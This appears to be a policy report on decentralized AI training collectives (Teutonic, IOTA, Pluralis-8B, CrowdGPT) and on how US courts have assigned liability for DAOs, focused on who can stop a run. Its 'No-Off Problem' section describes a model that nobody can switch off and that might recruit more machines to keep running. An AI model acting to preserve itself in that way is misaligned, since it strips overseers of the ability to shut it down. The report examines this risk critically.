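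Steeves said he had written the original version of Covenant AI's mechanism himself, and that it was too limited because it made everyone use the same hardware. His replacement is a contest in which miners try to improve on the current best model, called the king:

1. A miner takes the king and trains a copy alone, with any data, hardware or method, as long as the model's design stays compatible.
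2. The miner submits the result as a challenger.
3. A validator tests both models on the same passages of 2,048 tokens. The choice of passages depends on the blockchain record of the submission, which makes it hard for the miner to prepare for them.
4. For each passage, the validator subtracts the challenger's loss from the king's. A positive result means that the challenger predicted the text better.
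5. The validator checks whether the average improvement could be luck. It draws 10,000 random samples from the list of results, calculates the average of each, and takes a value near the bottom of the range as a cautious estimate.
6. If the cautious estimate is above 0.0015, the challenger becomes king.

Suppose a challenger lowers the loss by 0.004 on average. It wins if the cautious estimate of that improvement is 0.002, but the king stays if results vary so much from passage to passage that the estimate is only 0.001. When Teutonic launched, the miner with the reigning king received all the miners' rewards until someone else won.

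Crucible Labs' *Bittensor Decentralized Training* (2024) distinguishes this kind of contest from networks in which miners train one model together, and it then counted Subnet 3 among the latter. The contest largely avoids the bandwidth problem because miners only download the king and upload a finished challenger, without exchanging updates during training. But each miner needs enough hardware to train the whole model, and the work put into a losing challenger is wasted.

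Teutonic is therefore a borderline case of a decentralized training collective. Its miners compete in successive rounds, and only the winner's result carries over to the next round, so they don't pool their GPUs in the usual sense.

### Teutonic-I 10B

The largest completed contest ran for 70 days, from June 2 to August 10, 2026. Challengers won 203 of the 2,163 duels. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* identifies the 191st king as the best and publishes its weights. Despite its name, the model has 8.6 billion parameters.

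It outscored Covenant-72B on 10 of 11 tests with less than an eighth of the parameters. It scored 75.3% on MMLU, against 67.1% for the older model, and 39.4% on a set of competition math problems, against 20.8%. Covenant-72B did better on HellaSwag, 80.6% to 79.4%.

It is hard to tell how much of this improvement came from the contest. Miners chose their own training data, and some could have used text written by stronger models. Dendrite Holdings doesn't name the 12 datasets in the contest's configuration, and doesn't say whether anyone checked them for test questions or whether the first king started from random weights. The model uses a design called Quasar, and an existing model called Quasar 10B scored 49.6% on MMLU, so the miners may have started from a model that was already trained.

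The compute is just as uncertain, because each miner decided how long to train and Dendrite Holdings gives no total. For a model of this size, reaching the lowest of the main compute thresholds would take:

10^23 ÷ (6 × 8.6 × 10^9) ≈ 1.9 × 10^12 tokens

That averages about 10 billion tokens for each of the 191 kings. Checking whether the model had crossed the threshold would require records from nearly 200 winning entries, whose miners might be anonymous. The 1,960 losing challengers also used compute, but none of it went into the final model.

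### The trillion-parameter run

Steeves had promised a much larger model. In April he said Teutonic would train a 1-billion-parameter model in a week, a 30-billion-parameter model in a month, and then a trillion-parameter model. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) put the trillion-parameter run in mid-to-late May.

The later models were much smaller. Teutonic finished the 1-billion-parameter run in April and started one with 3.3 billion parameters, according to TAO Daily's *Everything Bittensor Shipped in 7 Days*. Steeves then announced a 24-billion-parameter model that would reuse the same layers several times, a design described in TAO Daily's *Teutonic (SN3) Is Cooking a 24B Looped Transformer*. But the contest that began in June used the 8.6-billion-parameter model.

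The next model in the series has about 110 billion parameters, roughly a ninth of what Steeves had promised. greyAll's *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis* describes starting weights that are still random, so training had not begun. The model will use only about 7.3 billion parameters per token, so training it on a given amount of text would take slightly less compute than training Teutonic-I did.

But it will need far more memory, because a miner must hold all the parameters. Based on the figure Douillard and colleagues gave for a 100-billion-parameter model, each challenger would need about 1,200 gigabytes to train this model, and about ten times as much to train one with a trillion parameters. As the models grow, fewer miners will be able to compete, and it would be much harder to call a contest with only a few well-equipped entrants decentralized.

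### The run that joined 128 machines

A separate project on Bittensor was pooling hardware at the same time. On June 3, 2026, Steeves started a run on IOTA, a subnet developed by the company Macrocosmos. Setup took him about five minutes and cost about 5 TAO. TAO Daily's *128 Strangers, 5 Minutes, 5 TAO, One Model* reports that the run joined 128 machines belonging to 128 people.

IOTA uses pipeline parallelism, and a program called the orchestrator assigns each machine its slice of the model. The subnet pays miners in proportion to their estimated contributions. Its developers had previously held contests in which the best model took all the rewards, but they changed the system because the contests wasted the other miners' work and limited models to what one miner could hold. Subnet 3 had just made the opposite change.

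The run had an impressive number of participants but involved very little compute. The target was a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 50 billion tokens, which would take about 9 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a sixtieth of INTELLECT-1's total. Macrocosmos has since reported pretraining at a much larger scale in *Orion-100B*, where it lists permissionless participation and consumer hardware among the things it still intends to demonstrate. Its largest work therefore doesn't show that 128 strangers could train a model of that size.

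### Who answers for Teutonic

The table compares the six functions in the two projects. The entries marked "probably" are inferences from how each system works.

| Function | Teutonic-I 10B | The 128-machine run on IOTA |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a run | Steeves and his team | Steeves, on Macrocosmos's system |
| Admitting contributors | Open to miners; validators decided which challengers won | Open to miners; the orchestrator assigned the work |
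| Supplying compute | Each miner separately | 128 machines together |
| Paying for it | Miners paid first; winners earned new tokens | Miners paid first; all contributors earned new tokens |
| Holding and publishing the weights | Miners could get each king; Dendrite Holdings published the best | Each machine held a slice; probably Macrocosmos could assemble the whole |
| Stopping the run | Probably Steeves's team | Probably Macrocosmos, through the orchestrator |

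Steeves is the most obvious accountable operator of Teutonic-I. He designed and launched the contest and is the first of four named authors on the model's technical report. The miners trained the model, but they had no say in the basic design or the test that decided who won.

The official owner of a subnet may not be the person who runs it. Dare still held Subnet 3's owner key after he had publicly left Bittensor, while Steeves was using the subnet to train new models. A regulator who looked up the owner on the blockchain at that point would have contacted Dare instead of Steeves.

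## Training on consumer hardware: Pluralis and CrowdGPT

Each peer in the Covenant-72B run needed at least eight data-center GPUs, largely because it had to hold the whole model. Pluralis Research, a startup, avoids this by splitting a model among participants. CrowdGPT, a volunteer project, uses a model small enough to fit on one gaming GPU.

Pluralis also wants to keep the slices apart permanently, so that nobody can copy the finished model and run it elsewhere. Alexander Long (2024), in *Decentralized Training Looms*, described the company's goal as an "open, uncensored, decentralized, publicly owned" competitor to the few companies that dominate the field. If the plan worked as intended, there might be nobody who could switch the model off.

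### Fitting a pipeline onto home internet

Pluralis uses pipeline parallelism, so intermediate results have to cross the network at every boundary between slices. Pluralis-8B, the company's main 2026 model, has 5,120 numbers per token at each of these boundaries and reads passages of 4,096 tokens. One passage therefore produces:

4,096 × 5,120 × 32 bits ≈ 671 million bits

Sending that over a 200-megabit connection takes 3.4 seconds, but a typical machine in the middle of the pipeline needed less than 0.3 seconds to process a passage. Without compression, its GPU would have been idle more than 90% of the time.

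Methods that discard information work badly here, because an error at one boundary affects every later layer. Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues (2025), in *Subspace Networks*, found that standard compression methods failed to train a model properly when pushed this far. They instead restricted the model so that there was nothing to discard:

1. Every machine gets the same short list of directions. Pluralis-8B uses about 51 out of a possible 5,120.
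2. Each layer adds its result to a running total, and the model's design lets it add only along those directions.
3. The total starts from a representation of the text that doesn't fit the restriction. Each machine has a copy of the fixed part of that representation and subtracts it before sending.
4. The machine sends 51 numbers per token instead of 5,120.
5. The next machine rebuilds the full total and adds the fixed part back.

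Suppose every result must lie along the direction (0.6, 0.8). A machine with the result (3, 4) can send the single number 5, and the receiver multiplies the direction by 5 to recover (3, 4) exactly. No layer can produce (4, 3), because it lies along a different direction. Pluralis-8B has 8.6 billion trainable parameters, and the same design would have about 12 billion without this restriction.

The restriction did little harm in tests. A restricted 640-million-parameter model trained on 12 billion tokens reached a perplexity of 12.53, against 12.61 for an unrestricted one. Ramasinghe and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 64 GPUs in four cloud regions across three continents, with links as slow as 60 megabits per second. Training kept pace with a run on the same number of GPUs in a single region, while the uncompressed version was 13 times slower. One team controlled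 all the machines, so the test didn't involve strangers joining and leaving.

Slow links should matter less for larger models, because computation grows faster than communication as layers get wider. In the two models that Avraham and colleagues compared, the number of directions also grew only from 40 at a width of 2,048 to 51 at a width of 5,120. But a larger model needs more slices or more memory per machine. More slices mean more trips across the network for each passage, and larger slices take newcomers longer to download.

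### The Pluralis-8B run

Pluralis first tried the method in public in 2025 with Node0, a run in which volunteers trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model. Several machines held copies of each slice of the model and had to exchange compressed gradients before every training step. Waiting for those exchanges became the main bottleneck.

For Pluralis-8B, the machines with the same slice trained separately and averaged 5% of their parameters every 20 steps, so each parameter was averaged every 400 steps. The averaging ran in the background while training continued. For example, if a parameter is 1.00 when a round begins and the group's average is 0.96, a machine that has since moved its own copy to 1.01 applies only the correction of −0.04. Its copy ends up at 0.97, which preserves the 0.01 change from training during the averaging.

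The run lasted from May 14 to June 23, 2026, and processed 500 billion tokens. Avraham and colleagues measured its compute at 3.08 × 10^22 FLOP, somewhat more than the usual formula gives. The measured total is about half of INTELLECT-1's and less than a third of the lowest of the main compute thresholds.

After 5,000 steps on its own machines, Pluralis opened the run to anyone with suitable hardware, and 176 outside operators contributed 330 machines. No more than about 60 machines could participate at once, and demand was much higher. Of the 612 internet addresses that asked to join, 208 got in, after a median wait of 5.8 hours.

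Contributors needed a GPU with at least 24 gigabytes of memory, from a list of permitted models. Two gaming cards, the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090, made up 55% of the machines. Most of the others had workstation cards, and 22% had the L40S, which is a data-center card. The rest of a typical contributor's equipment was well above the minimum:

| | Requirement | Median contributor |
|---|---|---|
| Main memory | At least 80 GB | 504 GB |
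| Download speed | At least 200 megabits per second | 703 megabits per second |
| Network delay | At most 80 milliseconds | 28 milliseconds |

Few home computers have 504 gigabytes of memory, so many contributors were probably using servers fitted with consumer cards. The joining procedure also favored machines that could stay connected. A new machine usually started with an outdated copy of its slice, spent 400 steps only receiving corrections, and then trained for another 100 steps before its parameters counted toward the average. At about 50 seconds per step, the 500 steps took nearly seven hours, so someone who lent a gaming PC overnight would have contributed very little.

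The system processed about 170,000 tokens per second. It was 63% as efficient as a cluster of H100s, measured by tokens processed relative to the GPUs' rated speed. When many contributors left at once around step 40,000, the model's loss rose but recovered within a few thousand steps.

Avraham and colleagues judged the model by its training loss, which ended at 2.41, because they were testing the system rather than trying to make the best possible model. A reference model trained on a conventional cluster for 27,000 steps had a slightly lower loss over that period. Both models used the same restricted design and partial averaging, so the small gap shows how much unreliable machines and connections raised the loss, but not how much those design choices did.

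### Weights that nobody can collect

Even if each participant holds only one slice of the model, an attacker could collect every slice by repeatedly leaving and rejoining under new names. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) proposes repeatedly changing the slices so that those collected at different times don't fit together.

A model with two slices and one number in each shows the idea. The first slice multiplies its input by 6 and the second by 5, so together they multiply by 30. The network picks a random number, say 2, then multiplies the first slice by it and divides the second by it. The slices become 12 and 2.5, which still give 30. Later the network does the same with 4, and they become 48 and 0.625. If an attacker copied the first slice before this later change and the second slice after it, the copies would be 12 and 0.625, which give only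 7.5.

The proposed system uses large random matrices instead of single numbers. Neighboring machines apply each matrix and its inverse, then delete both. To combine slices from different times, an attacker would have to reconstruct all the changes in between.

The changes barely affect a working model. After 10,000 changes, the perplexity of two small open models had risen by less than 0.01. With a change every 30 seconds, running a model took about 3% longer and used 10% more GPU memory. Three sizes of GPT-2, an old OpenAI design, also trained as well as usual.

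Long and colleagues then tested whether an attacker could repair a mismatched model with more training. They combined incompatible slices of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, and the result at first performed about as badly as a model with random weights. Repairing it took at least 60% of the compute needed to train a model of the same quality from scratch. The method therefore doesn't prevent theft, but stealing the model would reduce the compute an attacker needs by at most 40%.

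An attacker could also succeed by getting every slice before the changes made them incompatible. The estimated chance of this is:

probability ≈ (T − 2) × (3pR)^S

Here T is the number of changes, p is the attacker's share of the machines, R is the number of copies of each slice, and S is the number of slices. If the network has just enough machines to fill every place, 3pR equals three times the attacker's machines divided by the number of slices. With one attacking machine and 32 slices, that is 3/32, which is raised to the 32nd power, so the attack is extremely unlikely to succeed. With three attacking machines and seven slices, the number in Pluralis-8B, it is 9/7, which is greater than 1, so the formula no longer guarantees any protection. The method seems to need many slices as well as mostly honest participants.

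All these tests were simulations on single machines. Pluralis-8B's published settings don't include the changing slices, and the run used a different training procedure from the GPT-2 tests. Avraham and colleagues say that no single party ever had the model's full weights, but Pluralis ran machines in all seven stages and regularly saved copies of their parameters, so it could have assembled the whole model.

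### The No-Off Problem

A model that nobody can copy might also be one that nobody can stop. Long (2024), in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, set out this danger in December 2024, in a paper that nevertheless argued for building such systems. The argument begins with money:

1. Volunteers can't match the largest companies. Folding@home peaked at 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP per second in 2020, about a three-hundredth of the capacity of the GPUs Meta planned to buy by the end of 2024.
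2. Payment can attract far more hardware. Bitcoin mining used about 17 gigawatts in 2022, roughly 70 times what Meta's GPUs would draw.
3. Contributors should therefore earn shares in the model. Those shares are valuable only if nobody can take the model and run it more cheaply elsewhere.
4. The finished model then exists only on the participants' machines, and it keeps running as long as enough of them stay online.

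A company can shut down its own model by cutting the power to its servers, but a collectively held model would stop only if so many participants left at nearly the same time that the remaining machines could not run it. Participants would lose income by leaving, and newcomers could replace them to earn it. Long adds that a model good enough at influencing people might recruit more machines itself, even without being self-aware.

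Outsiders could try to sabotage a dangerous training run by joining it and sending bad updates, but this would work only if the network couldn't detect those updates. Collectives need better verification to admit strangers safely, and that verification would also prevent outsiders from stopping a dangerous run this way. The last resort might then be to disrupt the physical communication lines.

Long calls this the most significant long-term risk of the approach but considers the concentration of AI in a few companies worse. If most students learned from AI tutors built on a handful of models, the companies that own those models could shape what people believe. Smaller countries would depend on models they had no say in. Competing companies have reasons to neglect safety, while shared ownership would reward cooperation. Outsiders could also inspect a collective's data and methods, and nobody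 could remove a model's safeguards unless other participants agreed.

The first two points are the most convincing. The claim about racing is weaker, because rival collectives could compete with each other and with the existing companies. Long accepts that participants with more compute would have more influence, and owners of large data centers could join. Public training data doesn't reveal everything a model will do. Long and colleagues later acknowledged that their method prevents people from inspecting or disabling the weights, and that it could help someone run a harmful service without fear of a takedown. They suggest that participants monitor the model together, but the participants would be earning money from it.

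The Bitcoin comparison is also limited because mining machines are specialized and can't train language models. The figure shows only how much equipment people will buy when the rewards are high enough. A collective would first need a model valuable enough to pay for a similar investment.

### Who could have stopped Pluralis-8B

Pluralis could have stopped its 2026 run at any time, because its own machines ran the first stage, which takes in the text, and the last, which measures the model's errors. Losing either stage would have ended training immediately. Contributors could join only the five middle stages, and only Pluralis machines calculated the averages that kept the copies of each slice of the model similar. Avraham and colleagues write that the run "was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes".

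Pluralis also controlled who took part. Its admission server, the Authorizer, checked that each machine was running unmodified software and gave it a short-lived credential. The company could remove a contributor by refusing to renew the credential.

Contributors had much less power. If they had all left, Pluralis would still have had four machines in each middle stage and could have continued more slowly. Pluralis also probably supplied more than half of the computing capacity. Its machines in the first and last stages alone accounted for 30%, and the total reaches about 56% if its 20 middle-stage machines had equally fast GPUs.

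The contributors couldn't easily have continued without Pluralis, either. The software is public, but no contributor's machine held the first or last stage of the model. INTELLECT-1's contributors could have continued more easily because each of their nodes had the whole model. Pluralis-8B's training ended after 60,000 of 154,900 scheduled steps, and most of the contributors' machines weren't involved in any decision about when to stop.

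For the No-Off Problem to arise, Pluralis would have to hand over the first and last stages, the averaging, the saved copies and the admission of newcomers. The company aims for a system that needs no central coordination, and its compressed design makes the first stage much lighter, so contributors might eventually be able to run it. But they would still need a reliable way to check each other's work and a way to agree on software updates. Until then, Pluralis is clearly the accountable operator.

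### CrowdGPT: a small model and a central server

CrowdGPT has a simpler design. By December 2026 its volunteers were training a shared model on gaming PCs through a central server, which crashed under the demand. CrowdGPT's *Crowd-v1*, the model's download page, lists the model at 657,787,392 parameters. A figure of 502 million also appears once on the page, but the count calculated from the listed dimensions matches the larger number exactly.

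Training Crowd-v1 takes roughly 7 gigabytes of memory, an estimate based on the figures Douillard and colleagues gave for a much larger model. Many gaming cards have that much, so each volunteer can hold the whole model. Anyone can also download the starting weights under a license that allows almost any use. Pluralis's plan to pay contributors from a model that nobody can copy would therefore not work for Crowd-v1.

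The published weights are random starting values, and the page warns that they contain no useful knowledge of language. It gives no benchmark scores to show how a trained version would compare with other models under a billion parameters. The project is also far below the compute thresholds. To reach even 10^23 FLOP, volunteers would have to train the model on about 25 trillion tokens, 50 times as many as Pluralis-8B used.

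The table compares the six functions in the two projects. The entries marked "probably" are inferences from the way each project works.

| Function | Pluralis-8B | CrowdGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a run | Pluralis | Probably the developer, known as Vxtzq |
| Admitting contributors | Pluralis's Authorizer, which accepted any suitable machine when there was room | Probably the central server |
| Supplying compute | Pluralis and 176 outside operators | Volunteers |
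| Paying for it | Probably each party for its own machines | Probably volunteers for their PCs and the developer for the server |
| Holding and publishing the weights | Contributors held middle slices; Pluralis had every stage | Volunteers can hold full copies; the project publishes the starting weights |
| Stopping the run | Pluralis | Whoever controls the server |

CrowdGPT is easier to stop than the system Long describes, because one person or group can turn off the server. But it may be harder to find out who that is, because CrowdGPT names only Vxtzq as its author and doesn't mention a company. Pluralis, by contrast, publishes its research under its staff's names.

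## How courts have treated organizations with no operator

CrowdGPT identifies its developer only by a handle, and a fully open version of Psyche might have no named organizer. If a model from such a project caused harm, the victim would first have to find someone to sue. No court appears to have ruled on a decentralized training collective, but American courts have dealt with several cryptocurrency projects whose founders said nobody was in charge.

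Most of those projects involved decentralized autonomous organizations, or DAOs. A DAO makes decisions through token votes, carries them out through smart contracts, and often has no registered legal entity. Bittensor already has some of these features, and Psyche could become a DAO if Nous handed its remaining powers to token holders.

### The Ooki DAO: a penalty with no defendant in court

A company called bZeroX ran software for trading cryptocurrency with borrowed money. In August 2021 its founders, Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner, transferred control to the holders of the project's token, who formed what later became the Ooki DAO. Kistner had said publicly that regulators would be unable to make the project comply because "we've given it all to the community".

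The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives in the United States, sued the DAO anyway in 2022. The DAO had nobody appointed to receive court papers. According to Baker McKenzie's *Service of Process on a DAO* (2022), the agency delivered them through a help chat box on the DAO's website and gave notice in an online forum. When it emerged that the agency knew who two of the token holders were, Judge William Orrick required it to serve them as well.

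Orrick treated the DAO as an unincorporated association, a group of people who join together for a common purpose without a charter. A plaintiff can sue such a group under its own name. The CFTC argued that people clearly join a DAO when they vote their tokens, according to Ifrah Law's *CFTC Wins Suit Against DAO with Potential Broad Implications for DAO Ecosystem*. By that test, someone who bought tokens but never voted might not be a member.

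On June 8, 2023, Orrick held that the DAO was a "person" under the Commodity Exchange Act and had violated it. He imposed a penalty of $643,542 and permanently banned the DAO from trading, as the CFTC (2023) announced the next day. He also ordered the DAO, and any company that hosted its website or registered its domain name, to take the site down.

This was a default judgment, which a court can enter when a defendant doesn't respond. Four outside groups had filed briefs challenging the way the CFTC served the DAO, so Orrick heard some opposing arguments before he decided that the DAO was an association. But nobody appeared for the DAO to dispute the facts, and a DAO that defended itself might do better. The judgment also leaves open whether an ordinary member would have to pay. The CFTC found the founders liable in a separate administrative order, both for controlling bZeroX and as members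 of the DAO.

### When token holders become business partners

Partnership law poses a greater risk to members. In California, two or more people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners form a general partnership, even if they never intended to and never signed or registered anything. Partners are jointly and severally liable for the partnership's debts, so a creditor can collect the full amount from any one of them. If five partners owe $10 million and only one has any money, that partner may have to pay it all and then try to recover the others' shares. A shareholder in a corporation, by contrast, can usually lose only the money invested.

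A lawsuit over the same project as the Ooki case tested whether this rule applies to DAOs. In November 2021 one of the project's developers opened a phishing email, which gave a hacker the private key to users' funds on two blockchains. The hacker stole about $55 million. Nineteen users who together lost $1.7 million sued for negligence. In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California let the case go ahead against Kistner and two investors.

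The court found it plausible that the token holders were partners. They could propose and vote on decisions, including whether to hire people or pay themselves from the treasury. The plaintiffs argued that anyone who held a token was a partner. The defendants called this a radical expansion of partnership law, but the court disagreed, noting that the defendants had chosen not to register the DAO as a limited liability company or similar body. The defendants also suggested that some of the victims might be partners, since the victims might have held tokens too.

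Another company, Leveragebox, was operating the trading platform when the theft happened. The court dismissed the claim against it because operating the platform was not enough to make it a partner, and the plaintiffs had not alleged that it held tokens, helped to manage the DAO or shared in its profits.

The second partnership case involved Lido DAO, a much larger business. Lido pools customers' Ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, and puts it up as collateral to help run that blockchain. It keeps 5% of the rewards. Andrew Samuels bought about 132 of Lido's own tokens on an exchange and sold them at a loss. One of Lido's founders lived in Cyprus, another in the Cocos Islands, and the third had no known address. Samuels sued the DAO and four investment firms under a law that lets buyers of unregistered securities recover their money.

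In *Samuels v. Lido DAO*, Judge Vince Chhabria (2024) rejected an argument by a company called Dolphin that Lido was only autonomous software, which anyone could copy and run. According to the complaint, Lido took votes, kept a treasury and had hired more than 70 people, and software doesn't do those things by itself. Samuels was suing whoever ran this particular copy, so it didn't matter that others were free to use the code. By the same reasoning, the organizer of a training run on public software could not escape a lawsuit by pointing out that anyone else could have started the same run.

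Chhabria then considered each investor separately:

| Investor | What the complaint alleged | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Paradigm | Bought 100 million tokens and guided Lido's development | Plausibly a partner |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Bought $70 million of tokens and said it would take part in governance | Plausibly a partner |
| Dragonfly | Bought $25 million of tokens, then voted to sell itself more | Plausibly a partner, but a closer call |
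| Robot Ventures | Took part in a token purchase and praised the project | Claim dismissed |

This is narrower than the theory in *Sarcuni*, because an investor had to do more than hold tokens. Samuels argued that only holders who could participate meaningfully in running the business were partners. Chhabria let the case continue on that theory, but said later evidence might show a smaller partnership, perhaps only the founders, or a larger one that included every token holder. He also held that an agreement to share profits is evidence of a partnership but not a requirement.

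Both rulings came at an early stage, when a judge assumes that the plaintiff's facts are true and asks only whether they would support a claim. Neither court found that any investor was a partner or ordered anyone to pay. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, notes that Samuels's case could still fail. It adds that someone who buys tokens later could take on potentially limitless liability for things the organization had already done.

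### Code that nobody owns

The defense that there was only software failed for Lido but partly succeeded for Tornado Cash, a mixer, which is a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from. A user might deposit 100 Ether in a shared pool, receive a password, and later withdraw 100 Ether to a different address. If many people use the pool at once, outsiders can't easily tell which withdrawal belongs to which deposit.

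The US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in 2022 because North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money. Six users challenged the decision. The law allowed the government to block property in which a foreign person or country had an interest, so the main question was whether Tornado Cash's pools, which are smart contracts, were property. In 2020, more than 1,100 people took part in a procedure that permanently removed the developers' ability to change or delete at least 20 of Tornado Cash's smart contracts, including the pools.

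The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the users in November 2024. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, Judge Don Willett (2024) reasoned that property must be ownable, and that nobody could own these contracts because nobody could control them or keep others out. The lower court, which had ruled for the Treasury, had compared the contracts to a vending machine. Willett answered that a vending machine has an owner who can unplug it, whereas Tornado Cash's developers could not have stopped the North Koreans from using the contracts.

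This ruling went further than the partnership cases because the court decided the legal question instead of letting a lawsuit continue. But it covers only the meaning of "property" in a sanctions law, as applied to contracts that nobody can change. The court took no position on whether Tornado Cash was an entity that the government could sanction. Some of Tornado Cash's other contracts could still be changed, including one that kept a list of middlemen and collected fees for token holders. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* says the reasoning would not seem to apply to the many DAOs that keep some control over their networks.

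Bittensor would probably fall outside the ruling too, since two of its three keyholders can replace the chain's code. Psyche's position depends on whether anyone can still upgrade its contract. Even with unchangeable code, a training run would differ from a mixer's pool because it needs people to keep supplying GPUs for that particular job, and GPUs are clearly property. Published weights are more like the pools, because once thousands of people have downloaded a model, its publisher can't take it back or stop them from using it. A court might still decide that weights are property, because each copy is on a computer that somebody controls.

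### A developer convicted over code he couldn't change

On August 6, 2025, after a four-week trial in New York, a jury convicted Roman Storm, one of Tornado Cash's three founders, despite the argument that nobody could control the pools. He was found guilty of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business, which carries a maximum sentence of five years. Mayer Brown's *The Tornado Cash Trial's Mixed Verdict* (2025) reports that the jurors could not agree on two more serious charges, conspiracy to launder money and conspiracy to violate sanctions. The judge declared a mistrial on those charges, which left prosecutors free to try him on them again.

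The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, in *Founder Of Tornado Cash Crypto Mixing Service Convicted*, describes evidence that Storm and his partners created the main features of the Tornado Cash mixer, paid for infrastructure it needed, promoted it, and took out more than $12 million in profits. The office also said that Storm knew criminals were using the mixer and kept it going after the FBI had publicly linked one large theft to North Korea.

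Juries don't explain their verdicts, so it's unclear which of these facts mattered most. A programmer who published code and then had nothing more to do with it would have a much better defense, but an organizer of a training run is rarely in that position. Covenant AI, for example, changed the learning rate and the reward rules while Covenant-72B was training, so its organizers could hardly say that the code ran by itself.

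The charge that led to Storm's conviction is harder to apply to AI developers, because it depended on a law that requires certain businesses to get a license before moving other people's money. AI developers would face a similar risk only if a law placed duties on whoever trains or publishes a model.

### Registering a body that people can sue

DAO members can avoid most of the partnership risk by forming a recognized legal entity. By 2023 Tennessee, Utah and Wyoming had passed laws that limit liability for DAOs, according to Dechert's *Federal Court Holds DAO Members Can Be Treated as General Partners*. Wyoming's law lets a DAO register as a limited liability company, which can own property, sign contracts and appoint someone to accept court papers. If the company loses a lawsuit, it pays from its own assets, and its members normally lose no more than they put in.

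In 2024 Wyoming added another option, the decentralized unincorporated nonprofit association, for groups of at least 100 members with a nonprofit purpose. The association is legally separate from its members, so a victim can sue it by name, and members don't owe its debts merely because they belong to it. It can pay people for their work but can't distribute profits as dividends. A collective that pays for GPU time and gives its model away might qualify, but one that promised token holders a share of the model's earnings probably would not.

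Neither kind of entity protects people from liability for their own wrongdoing, such as a member deliberately training a backdoor into a model. Victims would know exactly whom to sue, but they may not gain much because the entity might have almost no money.

The entity also has to run the project. Lido's founders had set up companies to operate a website, but the companies stated in their own documents that they didn't control the DAO, so Chhabria refused to treat the companies as evidence that no partnership existed. For the same reason, a foundation that only published a collective's weights would do little to protect the collective's other members.

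Registration can also conflict with the strategy that worked in *Van Loon*. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* points out that one DAO law requires smart contracts to "be capable of upgrade or amendment". A DAO that complies may make its contracts subject to sanctions again, because somebody can change them.

Investors' liability depends heavily on the project's legal structure. Paradigm, one of the alleged partners in Lido, supplied most of Nous Research's $50 million funding round in 2025. As a shareholder in a company, Paradigm would normally risk only its investment. If Nous turned Psyche into an unregistered DAO and Paradigm used a large token holding to help govern it, Paradigm could face the same kind of claim Samuels brought.

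### A harmful model from a token-funded run

Suppose a Bittensor subnet trains a large model, pays GPU contributors in new tokens, and publishes the weights. Criminals use the model to break into a hospital's computers, and the hospital loses $20 million and sues in California. None of the courts above considered a case like this, so the comparisons below are analogies, not settled law.

| Possible defendant | Closest match | What the hospital could argue | The best defense |
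|---|---|---|---|
| Founder of the network | Kistner | Designed the system, promoted it and still has influence over it | Didn't choose or train this model |
| Subnet owner | Storm | Launched the run, set its rules and received 18% of the subnet's new tokens | Criminals, not the owner, caused the harm |
| Leading validator | Paradigm | Had a large stake and decided which updates counted | Applied scoring rules that someone else wrote |
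| GPU contributor | Leveragebox | Helped to train the model and earned tokens for it | Supplied a service and made no decisions |
| Token holder | Robot Ventures, or Dragonfly if the holder votes | Helped to fund the run and hoped to profit | Had no say over the model |

The subnet owner is the most obvious target if, like Covenant AI, it also organized the run. The hospital could sue such an owner for negligence without having to show that anyone was a partner. If the owner had no money or was out of reach, the hospital could try to prove a partnership and collect from everyone else in the table. But the owner recorded on the blockchain may be the wrong person, as Dare was for a time on Subnet 3.

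Profit sharing is a weak point in the comparison with partners. California presumes that anyone who receives a share of a business's profits is a partner, unless the share is payment for services. GPU contributors' tokens look more like payment for services, while the subnet owner's 18% looks more like a share of the business, although the network creates these tokens rather than earning them from customers. If the model is free, the defendants could argue that there was no business for profit. The hospital might answer that a successful model raises the price of the defendants' tokens. Chhabria accepted a similar argument about Lido, but he was deciding whether Lido had a financial reason to promote its tokens, a separate issue from partnership.

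Most participants in the run would also have less control than Lido's investors. Lido's token holders voted on the organization's decisions and chose who would do its main work, while Bittensor's token holders have no formal vote on changes to the network. They can, however, lock subnet tokens to support a new owner. Someone who used a large holding to install the owner who then trained the harmful model would start to resemble Dragonfly, unlike a contributor who sold each day's tokens to pay for electricity.

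Causation may be the hospital's biggest problem. The bZx users had entrusted their money to a project that promised to keep it safe, and earlier thefts had made another one foreseeable. The court relied on this relationship because California usually doesn't allow negligence claims for purely financial losses. The hospital had no such relationship with the subnet and might never have heard of the model, which criminals chose to misuse after its release. That rule would not apply to patients who were physically injured, but they would still have to show that the subnet's carelessness in training or releasing the model caused their injuries.

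The other cases didn't raise this difficulty. Samuels didn't have to show that Lido's promotion caused him to buy its tokens, and the government didn't have to prove that the Ooki DAO had injured a particular customer.

Linking the harm to one contributor would be harder still. In Covenant-72B, each peer supplied at most about a twentieth of a full round's combined update, and there were more than 6,000 rounds. Nobody could say which contribution gave a model the ability to attack a hospital. Treating the contributors as partners would remove that obstacle. In *Sarcuni*, the court held that the users could trace their losses to the partnership, which was enough for them to sue the alleged partners. If a court classed a contributor as a partner, that person could therefore owe the whole $20 million for a model that barely reflected their work.

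Anonymous defendants are harder to find, but they can still be sued. The CFTC won its case against a group whose members were mostly unidentified. Willett noted in *Van Loon* that once someone connects a blockchain address to a person, anyone can see that person's other transactions from the address in the public record. In another mixer case, an appeals court in Washington upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, the operator of Bitcoin Fog, and found the forensic evidence linking him to the service sufficiently reliable, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*. Prosecutors may have the time and money for that kind of investigation, but a hospital trying to identify 70 GPU contributors might not.

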